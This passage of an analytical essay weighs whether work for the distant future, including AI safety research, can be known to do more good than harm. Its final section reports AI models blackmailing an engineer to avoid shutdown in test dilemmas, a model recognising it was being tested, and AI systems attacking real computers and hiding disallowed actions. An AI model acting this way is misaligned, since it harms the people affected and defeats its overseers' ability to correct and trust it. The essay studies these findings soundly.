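|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

If the model includes space settlement, research on extinction has a higher expected value than public health when *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Near this threshold, cutting *r* to a tenth multiplies the benefit by about 10,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long and settlers can reach a thousand times as many stars in that time. At the threshold, nearly all the benefit comes in the first 75,000 years, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting events billions of years away.

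Nobody knows what *r* is. The most pessimistic academic estimate of present risk that Tarsney found is from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity a 50% chance of not surviving the century, or a risk of about 0.7% a year. Other estimates generally imply at least 0.01% a year, which is just below the threshold. If the risk stayed at Rees's level forever, public health would have a much higher expected value. Tarsney argues that a civilization that has survived another thousand years is probably safer than ours, but adds that new technology keeps creating dangers that earlier generations didn't imagine. We also don't know how soon another civilization might replace us. Scientists' estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe span more than 200 powers of ten.

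Historical evidence is more relevant to reforms than to extinction. The effects of Peru's mita may have lasted over 400 years, long enough to surprise economists. But if a reform's effects last 400 years on average, *r* is 0.0025, nearly 20 times the threshold. With Tarsney's other inputs, such a reform would produce less than one life-year of far-future benefit. Those inputs describe extinction, so a real calculation for a reform would need its own figures. However, he counts only benefits that come after a thousand years, and most effects of this kind would be gone by then.

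The results also depend heavily on *p*, which Tarsney deliberately set very low. Using one published estimate of the cost of reducing biological risks, Tarsney calculates that $1 million raises the probability of survival by between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Another estimate, that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, implies a gain of 10⁻⁷ per $1 million. At that rate, $1 million would buy 600 life-years for each year the difference lasts, and would overtake public health spending in 17 years even if nobody ever left Earth.

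So the case for preventing extinction could rest on an ordinary claim that a million dollars reduces a danger by one part in ten million, without assuming space travel or a very stable civilization. But that figure is an input to the model, and it's a forecast of an intervention's impact. People have found such forecasts hard to make even when they could look at a similar trial.

### Why uncertainty about the rate favours long-term work

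In Tarsney's model, uncertainty about *r* raises the expected value of the distant future. Suppose people settle the stars, and there is a 90% chance that *r* is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.00001. The average rate is 0.0009, and if that were the true rate, the million dollars would buy about five life-years. But the donor should average the benefits, not the rates. At the lower rate the money would buy 330 million life-years, and a 10% chance of that is worth 33 million. Almost all the expected value therefore comes from the unlikely case in which civilization is very stable.

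The same thing happens with much smaller probabilities. Tarsney suggests that it would be overconfident to give people less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever settling the stars, or, if they do, to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. Together these make a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplying that by 470 billion life-years gives about 470,000 life-years, or 47 times the benefit of public health, even if the research achieves almost nothing in the other 999,999 cases.

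More exotic possibilities raise the figure further. Future people might surround stars with machines that capture their energy and use it to run simulated minds, perhaps the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives per star. Tarsney gives this a one-in-a-million chance if people settle the stars. When he includes this and a small chance of faster travel, the million dollars has at least 160 billion times the expected value it would have if spent on public health.

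No observation can settle whether one in a million is a cautious probability for something like this. A reviewer of Tarsney's paper said they might put the probability of such machines, or of travel at 80% of the speed of light, as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case neither possibility would add almost anything to the expected value. Tarsney thinks the reviewer is overconfident, since the technology looks feasible and future people would have reasons to want the energy, but he admits that the evidence doesn't prove this.

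In Webb's model, the donor doubts whether the forecast is right, so she moves her estimate back towards zero. Tarsney's model treats uncertainty in the opposite way, because the donor knows that the good state is better and is unsure only how long the difference will last and how large it will become. The benefit can't fall below zero but can be enormous, so allowing for more possibilities usually raises the average.

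### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. The gain in probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is roughly the chance of getting heads on all of 45 or 46 coin tosses. Many people doubt that anyone should give up a near-certain chance to save hundreds of lives for a bet like that, however large the payoff.

To measure how much a decision depends on such bets, Tarsney suggests removing the best and worst outcomes of each option and seeing how much probability must be removed before the ranking changes. On cautious assumptions, the advantage of extinction research might depend on outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, about the chance of 60 heads in a row. Someone more optimistic about survival research and space settlement might have to remove outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻⁸ or more.

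One reply is that small chances add up. If a million donors each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster, they ignore a 63% chance that at least one of them would have succeeded. In Tarsney's calculation, humanity's labour over a thousand years raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, which few people would call negligible. A single donor adds very little to that chance because she can pay for only a tiny part of the work.

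This reply works for *p* but not for the other long shots. If advanced civilizations always destroy themselves within a few thousand years, they do so however many donors contribute. A million donors who bet on a very stable civilization will all win or lose together. So the objection is strongest when the value of the work depends on unlikely facts about the universe, and much weaker if a million dollars does cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million.

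Tarsney says there is no agreed way to modify the rule of maximizing expected value so that it avoids fanaticism. He has proposed a rule that sometimes lets people ignore small probabilities, and he considers this choice borderline under that rule. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we are willing to maximize expected value, but may depend heavily on probabilities that many people would rather ignore.

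### Both models begin with a benefit

Webb's weight lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a forecast benefit but can't turn it into a harm. Using this weight makes sense only if the forecasts are right on average. Bernard could correct the surrogate index because he knew the trials' real results, but no one can make that correction for forecasts about the year 3000. If people are consistently too hopeful about projects for the distant future, a harmful project could keep its positive estimate forever.

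Even with unbiased forecasts, the model implies that we soon lose confidence in whether an effect is positive or negative. Suppose the forecast is a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations, close to the average in the trials. With Bernard's numbers, the chance that the true effect is positive is about 92% at 5 years, 74% at 20, 62% at 60 and 52% at 540. The expected benefit at 540 years is still above zero, but the programme is then almost as likely to harm people as to help them.

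Tarsney makes a similar assumption openly. He sets aside harmful side effects to focus on how long a difference lasts. He notes that *p* could be negative, but assumes nobody would choose a project unless they thought it made survival more likely. He also assumes that a universe with a civilization in it is better than one without, which Schwitzgebel says we can't know over a billion years.

Tarsney takes this last doubt seriously. A civilization might last for millions of years while drifting between good and bad institutions, so that preserving it has an expected value close to zero. He thinks the good and the bad are unlikely to balance almost exactly. But if they don't, the total could be negative, and we can't tell from the model whether it is.

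Because the stakes are so large, a small change in confidence about the sign of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 51% chance that her million dollars raises the probability of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and a 49% chance that it lowers it by the same amount. Her expected gain is 2% of what it would be if she were certain of the increase, but if people settle the stars, the research still does more expected good than public health as long as *r* is below about 0.00005. At 50% the expected gain is zero, however long civilization lasts. At 49% the expected harm is as large as the expected gain at 51%, and it increases with how long civilization might last.

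## Arguments over whether the sign of a far-future effect can be known

If civilization lasts long enough, the donor in Tarsney's model needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure that her gift makes survival more likely. The philosopher James Lenman gave a reason to doubt that anyone can be even that sure when he argued, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), that we have no idea what the long-run consequences of our actions will be. He was criticizing consequentialism, the theory that consequences alone make an action right or wrong, but the problem affects anyone who thinks consequences matter at all.

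### Small acts change who is born

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), Lenman's argument begins with the claim that many important acts directly change which people come to exist, and that a great many trivial acts do so indirectly. Those people act and have children of their own, so the consequences keep multiplying in ways nobody can trace. The consequences we can foresee are tiny by comparison.

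Even a trivial act can change who is born, as Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, you and she reach every place at a slightly different time, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child they have. Everything that child does is partly a consequence of your stopping. The number of people who exist because you stopped grows with each generation.

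Some philosophers have hoped that such effects fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that a whole human life matters far more than one safe crossing, and that later generations contain more of these changed lives. We also cannot rely on the good and bad effects to balance out. Suppose the crossing is worth 1 unit, and it sets off 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add a unit or take one away. The later effects will typically add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 units, and there is a 49.6% chance that they do more harm than the crossing did good.

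Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. If knowing the sign of an act means knowing whether its consequences will be good or bad overall, nobody knows the sign of any act, including feeding a hungry child.

### No reason to expect either direction

People who weigh consequences can use expected values instead, and Greaves thinks this mostly removes the problem. Stopping might lead to the birth of a tyrant and walking on to the birth of a great doctor, but you have no reason to think this more likely than the reverse. If you give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel when you compare the acts, as the unknown digits did in the chaotic number rule, and only the old lady's safe crossing is left to consider.

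Lenman had already objected to this kind of reasoning. It relies on the principle of indifference, the principle that if your evidence favours none of several possibilities, you should consider them equally likely. This principle can give contradictory results. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten different colours.

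Greaves thinks the principle is much safer than Lenman supposes. The stories about the tyrant and the doctor form an obvious pair, because they differ only in which act leads to which birth. "Red" and "not red" don't match in that way. If someone gave a 90% probability to the story in which stopping produces the tyrant, while admitting she had no reason to, we would want to call that a mistake, but it's hard to explain why it is one without some version of the principle.

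### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls these cases simple and contrasts them with complex ones, where we have reasons to expect a good long-run effect and reasons to expect a bad one, but no clear way to weigh them. Handing out bed nets is an example. Thorstad notes that besides preventing deaths from malaria, it affects population size, economic growth and government services. A government might neglect its clinics because a charity is doing part of their work. Or healthier children might grow up to build a richer country with better clinics.

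Each of these two stories has its own mechanism and evidence, so we can't assume they are equally likely or equally important. Greaves says that nobody could apply the principle of indifference here, and that the problem is especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Everyday cases can look complex too. Stopping for the old lady delays a few drivers, who may take risks because they are late, so there is a slight reason to expect harm. We can usually ignore reasons like this because the visible benefit is much larger. A donor who gives mainly to benefit the distant future can't ignore them as easily, because her reasons for expecting a benefit are also indirect.

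### Thorstad's three limits

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, Thorstad asks how often the best thing we can do is an act whose expected long-run benefits outweigh any short-run effect we could achieve. He thinks this happens much less often than longtermists suppose, though he doesn't claim that we are always clueless. He gives three reasons for his view.

He calls one of them rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of a large long-run effect may fall faster than the size of the effect grows. Suppose a gift has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,000 people in the distant future, which is worth one life on average. If each tenfold increase in the number saved is a tenth as likely, each increase adds another expected life. If each is only a hundredth as likely, the increases add 0.1 lives, then 0.01, and so on, and the total stays below 1.12.

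Thorstad's evidence that most acts are like this includes the few lasting traces left by wartime bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The commenter trammell objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the bombs might have put the two cities about ten years behind where they would have been, and that the cities might have stayed ten years behind ever since. The objection appeared in a discussion that began with Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*.

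Thorstad's next reason is washing out, in which an act's possible long-run benefits and harms cancel in expectation. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent. He argues that someone who knows nothing about an act's long-run value should think a benefit of any given size is as likely as an equal harm, and that weak evidence shouldn't change her view much. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still very hard to say whether the change was good or bad.

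He uses the forecasting record to support this. The few studies of forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead, including Albright's and Kott and Perconti's, show mixed results, and he knows of none that test forecasts over centuries, apart from some in narrow areas of science. Few economists or risk analysts are willing to forecast that far ahead. When clients ask about very long-term risks, analysts increasingly plan for a range of dangers without estimating how likely each one is. How good the world is depends on health, education, population and much else, so it is harder to predict than any one of these.

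This evidence doesn't fully support Thorstad's conclusion. The studies mostly scored state forecasts, not impact forecasts. His formal version of the argument also uses essentially the same formula as Webb's, which can shrink an expected benefit but can't turn it into a harm. Thorstad says the cancelling needn't be perfect, but with high enough stakes it has to be extremely close to perfect. If an act might save or end ten trillion lives, a difference of one in a billion between the two probabilities amounts to an expected 10,000 lives.

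His remaining reason is that we don't know about most of our options. Suppose you have $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. Somewhere in the world there may be 17 children whose treatment, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. But nobody could find them, so in practice you choose among about half a dozen charities. It is much less likely that one of those has enormous long-run benefits.

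### The asteroid exception

Thorstad allows that longtermists may be right about the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids that the US Congress has funded since the 1990s. If the survey prevents human extinction, the effect could last a very long time. Scientists know a good deal about what an impact would do, and astronomers have a good record of predicting far in advance how objects in space will move. Congress also had a workable plan to consider. To judge the benefit, we only have to decide whether it's good for humanity to continue, which doesn't require forecasting health or education in the year 5000.

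The sign of the far-future effect is open to dispute even for asteroid detection. Finding asteroids may lead to research into deflecting them, and Thorstad mentions the worry that deflection technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids.

The numbers in his example also need correcting. The survey has found about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad assumes that one of these hits Earth every 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that the expected number of future lives is at least 10¹³. Counting only impacts in the next century, he puts the cost at about $7 for each expected life. But his inputs give

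10¹³ × (1/6,000) × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 1,667 expected lives

and $70 million divided by 1,667 is about $42,000 per life. We get $7 only if we leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact, although his own footnote says to include it. Thorstad gave the $7 figure in a working paper in 2021, and it is still there in the version that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted.

The correction matters because he compares the result with the several thousand dollars it costs to save a life through the best charities working today. On his most cautious estimate of the future population, the survey costs $42,000 per life saved, which is much worse value even if we assume that a warning would always be enough to save us. His one clear exception therefore fails on that estimate. With 10¹⁵ future lives the cost falls to $420, and the highest estimate he cites is 10⁵⁵. So to know whether the survey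 is better value than those charities, we need another long-range forecast, of how many people will ever live.

### Does one good option settle every donation?

In the discussion that Mathers started, trammell argued that Thorstad's reasons make no difference to decisions about where to donate. The argument comes from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which uses malaria nets as a rough upper limit on the good a donation can do in the near future. If a dollar for asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long run as a dollar for the best near-term charity does soon, then a donor has an option whose long-run benefits are larger than any short-run benefit she could buy. She needs only one such option, so it doesn't matter that the long-run effects of most others wash out.

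The logic is sound, but the argument works only if asteroid monitoring is that good. It is if early detection work costs 14 cents per life saved, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, but not if it costs $42,000, as Thorstad's cautious inputs imply. Another commenter, David T, pointed out that asteroid monitoring may already have all the money it needs. He added that if AI soon poses a serious risk of extinction, as most longtermists believe, asteroid monitoring protects a much shorter future than these estimates assume.

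Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists don't donate to asteroid monitoring if that is the example that proves them right. Trammell answered that nearly all longtermists think other projects are better, and that Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids because the benefits are easier to estimate. This is a fair defence of the claim that at least one good option exists, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether one of those other projects will do more good than harm.

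### A billion years from now

Schwitzgebel argues that we should ignore our expectations about effects a billion or more years away. One version of his argument starts from the possibility that the universe never ends. In that case, almost anything we do may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Even a 0.1% chance of this makes the expected total undefined. But the same problem arises when comparing giving to charity with burning down a neighbour's house, so it affects anyone who adds up all the consequences of an act, not only longtermists.

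In another version, about cluelessness, Schwitzgebel constructs arguments for conclusions that longtermists would hate and asks why their own arguments are any better. In one, humans are almost certain to destroy themselves within 10,000 years and will damage the planet when they do. If people instead stopped having children and died out peacefully now, dolphins and other animals could live on an undamaged Earth for a billion years. He assumes that humans provide 99% of the value of life on Earth while they exist, and that the catastrophe would halve the value of what remains. Peaceful extinction would then still be about twice as good over a billion years.

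Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument that a nuclear war could improve humanity's long-term chances of survival. Suppose a war now has a 5% chance of wiping us out, but would frighten any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% a century to 1.9%. The chance of surviving for 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. This advantage disappears if the survivors reduce the risk only to 1.95%, and nobody could estimate the effect of a war that precisely. Schwitzgebel uses the example to show that people can easily invent such stories and that we have no good way to tell which are right, not to advocate war.

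He means that we should give these distant effects no weight in our decisions. This is a stronger claim than saying that the chances of good and bad are close to even, say 50.1% and 49.9%, because a longtermist could still act on that difference if the stakes were high enough.

In the remaining version, Schwitzgebel grants that we might know the sign but says the effect would be negligible. Even if humanity becomes very safe after the next 10,000 years, with only a 1% chance in each million years that something cancels the good you did, the chance that the good lasts a billion years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. This is a reason to discount only benefits that come after a billion years. Tarsney's donor can expect most of her benefit much sooner, and Schwitzgebel accepts that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over a thousand years. He thinks the point where we should stop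 counting effects lies between a thousand and a billion years.

Richard Chappell's *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) replies to an earlier essay in which Schwitzgebel made similar points about the next million years. Chappell finds it far-fetched that we would learn wisdom from nuclear war, since small bands of people struggling through a nuclear winter are badly placed to acquire it. He thinks some things generally improve humanity's prospects, including economic growth, basic research and institutions that protect people's rights. He grants that these might turn out to be harmful, just as a drowning child you rescue might grow up to be another Hitler, but he thinks we need strong evidence before we assume so.

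Schwitzgebel answered in the comments that growth and research also give people more power to destroy themselves. Humanity probably faces more danger of extinction in the 21st century than it did in the 17th, because of technology. Chappell agreed that some technologies create new dangers and that it may be best to slow certain kinds of research. He still thinks greater wealth and knowledge are good unless there is some special reason to think otherwise.

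Chappell's presumption is reasonable for global health, where nobody has given a convincing reason to expect long-run harm. It is much less useful to someone funding work on a dangerous technology, where such a reason already exists. Neither philosopher can say how often things that look good turn out badly over thousands of years. The online platforms' experiments suggest that such reversals are uncommon, but those experiments lasted only months or a few years.

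### One best guess or a range of probabilities

Consider an act that lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point with probability 0.55, and raises it by one point otherwise. The expected reduction is

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.1 points

If the true probability is 0.50, the expected reduction is zero, so an error of 0.05 is enough to remove the whole benefit. A slightly larger error turns it into an expected harm. A donor would need a long record of similar acts to detect so small an advantage from experience, and no such record exists for work against global catastrophes. With 400 acts, the standard error of the success rate would be 2.5 percentage points, so a 55% rate would be barely distinguishable from 50%.

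Many people think she should go ahead anyway if 0.55 is her best guess. She may be wrong by 0.05, but if 0.60 is as likely as 0.50, they average 0.55 and the expected benefit is still 0.1 points. Chappell similarly defends ordinary expected-value judgements in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman's paper of the same title. He also argues that the distant consequences of our acts would matter even if we couldn't track them.

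Others deny that her evidence supports a single probability. They would describe her beliefs with imprecise probabilities, a range of values all compatible with what she knows. If the range runs from 0.45 to 0.65, the expected effect on the risk runs from an increase of 0.1 points to a reduction of 0.3. She can't take the middle of the range, because that would treat the values as equally likely, and she has no evidence for that either.

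If a small piece of good news raises every value in her range by 0.01, the range becomes 0.46 to 0.66, and she still can't say whether the act does more good than harm. If she had started with a single probability of exactly 0.50, the same news would have been enough for her to decide.

She needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* examines the maximality rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Here the rule allows her either to go ahead or to do nothing. If the range were 0.52 to 0.60, she would have to go ahead. Mogensen argues that once we take seriously the huge and inscrutable indirect effects of our acts, this plausible rule conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed, because it often permits them without requiring them.

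The same reasoning applies to malaria nets, because they also have long-run effects that we can't weigh. A sceptic can't use imprecise probabilities to argue against work for the distant future and then recommend nets as the safe choice, unless she has some further reason to give distant effects less weight.

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that the range has to be very wide, because we haven't thought of some of the most important consequences. We can't assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel, since the considerations we have noticed may be a biased sample. In the history of technology, for instance, unforeseen harms may have outnumbered unforeseen benefits. But people may also notice reasons against acting more quickly than reasons for it.

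Greaves and MacAskill respond that we can treat unknown possibilities like any other uncertainty, by putting them in a catch-all category and giving it a value. They acknowledge how much someone can miss, suggesting that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. A catch-all category wouldn't have helped her much, because she couldn't have worked out what value to give it.

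The maximality rule has a drawback of its own, since it can let someone turn down a sure gain. Suppose the donor is offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays her £12 if her act lowers the risk and loses her £10 if the act raises it. The second pays £12 if the act raises the risk and loses her £10 if the act lowers it. With her range of 0.45 to 0.65, each bet is favourable at some probabilities and unfavourable at others, so the rule lets her refuse both. Yet taking both would have earned her £2 whatever happened. People who prefer a single best guess see this as a sign that the rule is too lax. Its defenders can reply that she should consider the two bets together, and that inventing a precise probability would give her no more reason to trust it.

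### When fading accuracy hides the sign

Whether we can know the sign of an act's effects depends on how the act is supposed to bring about its distant benefits, so the fact that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods doesn't by itself show that the sign is unknown.

Suppose a reform works through a chain of consequences, and each link has a 90% chance of passing on a benefit as a benefit and a 10% chance of turning it into a harm (or a harm into a benefit). After *n* links, the chance that the effect is still good is

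(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

The donor's chance of predicting the sign correctly is 66% after five links and 50.6% after twenty. If she has no idea which way even one link works, the chance is exactly 50% from that link on, however well she understands the others. The sceptic's inference works well for acts like the sacking of Carthage, whose effects had to pass through two thousand years of politics. Hardly anyone would claim to know the direction of every link in that chain.

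Preventing extinction doesn't need a long chain, because extinct species don't come back. Suppose an act lowers the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point and leaves later risks unchanged. At any later time *t*, the chance that humanity still exists is higher by

1 percentage point × S(t)

where S(t) is the chance that a humanity that survives this century lasts until *t*. With a 1% risk in each later century, the difference is 0.37 points after 100 centuries and 0.007 after 500. It keeps shrinking but never becomes negative. The donor can know this without being able to predict anything else about the year 50,000. Schwitzgebel makes a related concession. If we could obliterate the whole planet, he says, it would be reasonable to think this might well make the next billion years much worse.

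The donor still has to judge whether survival is good. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for the title's claim but acknowledge that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it. Extrapolating from the present welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals doesn't settle the question. Schwitzgebel's dolphin example adds another difficulty, because a world without humans wouldn't necessarily be empty.

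She also has to know that her act lowers the risk this century. This requires forecasting its effects over years or decades, which is easier than forecasting over millennia but still hard.

The sign also depends on the assumption that later risks stay the same. Suppose the act raises the chance of surviving this century from 90% to 91%, but also leaves behind a dangerous technology that raises the risk in every later century from 1% to 1.02%, an increase far too small for anyone to measure. After about 55 centuries, humanity is less likely to exist than if she had done nothing. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives, counting this one, falls from 90 to 89.2, which makes the act's overall effect negative instead of positive.

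## Whether AI safety work is predictably net positive

A donor who pays for AI safety research usually hopes that it will help the distant future through a chain of four links:

1. The research changes how AI models behave.
2. Companies use it, so the systems people rely on behave better.
3. Better-behaved systems make the arrival of advanced AI go better.
4. The better outcome lasts.

A link can break, so that the work has no further effect. It can also flip, so that something good at one stage causes harm at the next. Suppose each of the four links has a 60% chance of passing on a benefit, a 30% chance of breaking and a 10% chance of flipping. The work then has a 76% chance of achieving nothing in the long run, a 15% chance of doing good and a 9% chance of doing harm. These figures are invented, but they show that a project can be likely to achieve nothing and still be more likely to help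 than to harm. To argue that we can't predict whether safety work is more likely to help or harm, a sceptic has to show that flips are about as likely as successes, not merely that most projects fail.

### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet, so its training has to carry over to new ones. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that took the harmful option in 22% of cases across three such tests.

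The first attempt trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do the harmful thing in situations closely resembling the tests. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Very different examples, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text.

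The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on cases similar to the tests generalized poorly by comparison. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on such cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

This is better evidence than a donor can get for most work aimed at the distant future, because researchers can train copies of the same model with and without the new material and compare them. But the work could also do harm. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general, so a company that sees a score near zero may release a system it would otherwise have held back. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into the inner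 workings of AI models, describes a related case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had realized when it was being tested.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods still worked on a test the systems hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten failures already had a public test, and the most dangerous failures of future systems may not have one.

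Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference to how a model behaved in realistic conversations and tasks. The two experiments used different models, documents and tests, so we can't tell which result is more typical.

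Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic and was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Their findings are compatible with his, since a few methods can generalize well while most do not. A typical project may well fail at the first link, so a donor should ask whether the researchers will test their method on cases unlike the ones they trained on.

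All these experiments used existing models, and they can't show that a method will still work on much more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned, meaning that they mostly try to do what people would want, but he remains very worried about future ones.

### From research to the systems people use

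Companies adopt safety research. According to Kutasov and colleagues, their methods and other changes to training have substantially improved Claude models since Opus 4.5. But Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models are also harder to supervise by reading their written reasoning, because they can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

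These incidents don't show that safety training failed to help, because there might have been more of them without it. We also can't credit the training with every year in which nothing terrible happened. Outside the laboratory there is no control group, so people who agree about most of the facts can still disagree about whether a piece of safety research did good.

### Did training on human feedback make AI safer?

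The best-documented disagreement concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

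Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder safety problems until they have built the basic solutions. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients as RLHF. Building a system also shows which predicted failures occur. He doubts that RLHF made AI much more profitable at the time, and he thinks other people would soon have developed it anyway. His rough guess is that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during his years there, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

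Christiano posted his defence on LessWrong, where Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users and made it easy for many more people to try, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

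Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his estimate of $10 billion in extra investment was an increase of 2 to 5%, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT at all, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the extra money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went towards building AI that matches people at everything. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

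Whether a few weeks matter depends on how much delay reduces risk. Suppose each year of delay would have cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Bringing AI forward by four weeks then adds about 0.08 points, and research on human feedback did more good than harm if it cut the risk by more than that. Nobody has measured how much either delay or the research reduces risk. Christiano also doubts that delay helps much. He argues that the longer people underestimate AI, the more abrupt progress will be when they catch up, and that most useful safety work will happen only once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous.

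Another commenter tried to use Christiano's argument against him, saying that if others would have developed the method anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that the harm still has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right that the dilemma doesn't show whether the work was net positive. If others would have done the same work a year later, he brought both its benefits and its harms forward by a year, which makes both smaller but doesn't tell us which is larger.

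Later evidence supports each side in part. Kutasov and colleagues write that human feedback on ordinary conversations was enough to align models when people mostly talked to them, but not once the models began to use tools and act on their own. So the method fixed a real problem, though not the one that worried safety researchers most. Habryka pointed to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that he called it economically unviable. If Microsoft trained it without human feedback, as one outside observer guessed, the method had more commercial value than Christiano thought.

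Everyone in this argument was looking back, and several had inside knowledge, yet they still couldn't agree on whether the net effect was good or bad. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to predict that the method would work and that it would help produce one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and then judge whether that was good.

### A safer company or one more competitor?

A similar dispute concerns people who start AI companies because they are worried about AI. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone. In 2021 several senior staff left to start Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. One of them was Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI.

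Defenders of such companies argue that somebody will build advanced AI whether or not careful people take part. By running a leading company, careful people can study the most capable models, decide how to train them and show competitors that safety measures are affordable. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues required access to Anthropic's models and training process. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a grantmaker to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. It would be hard to influence a model that way from outside the company that makes it.

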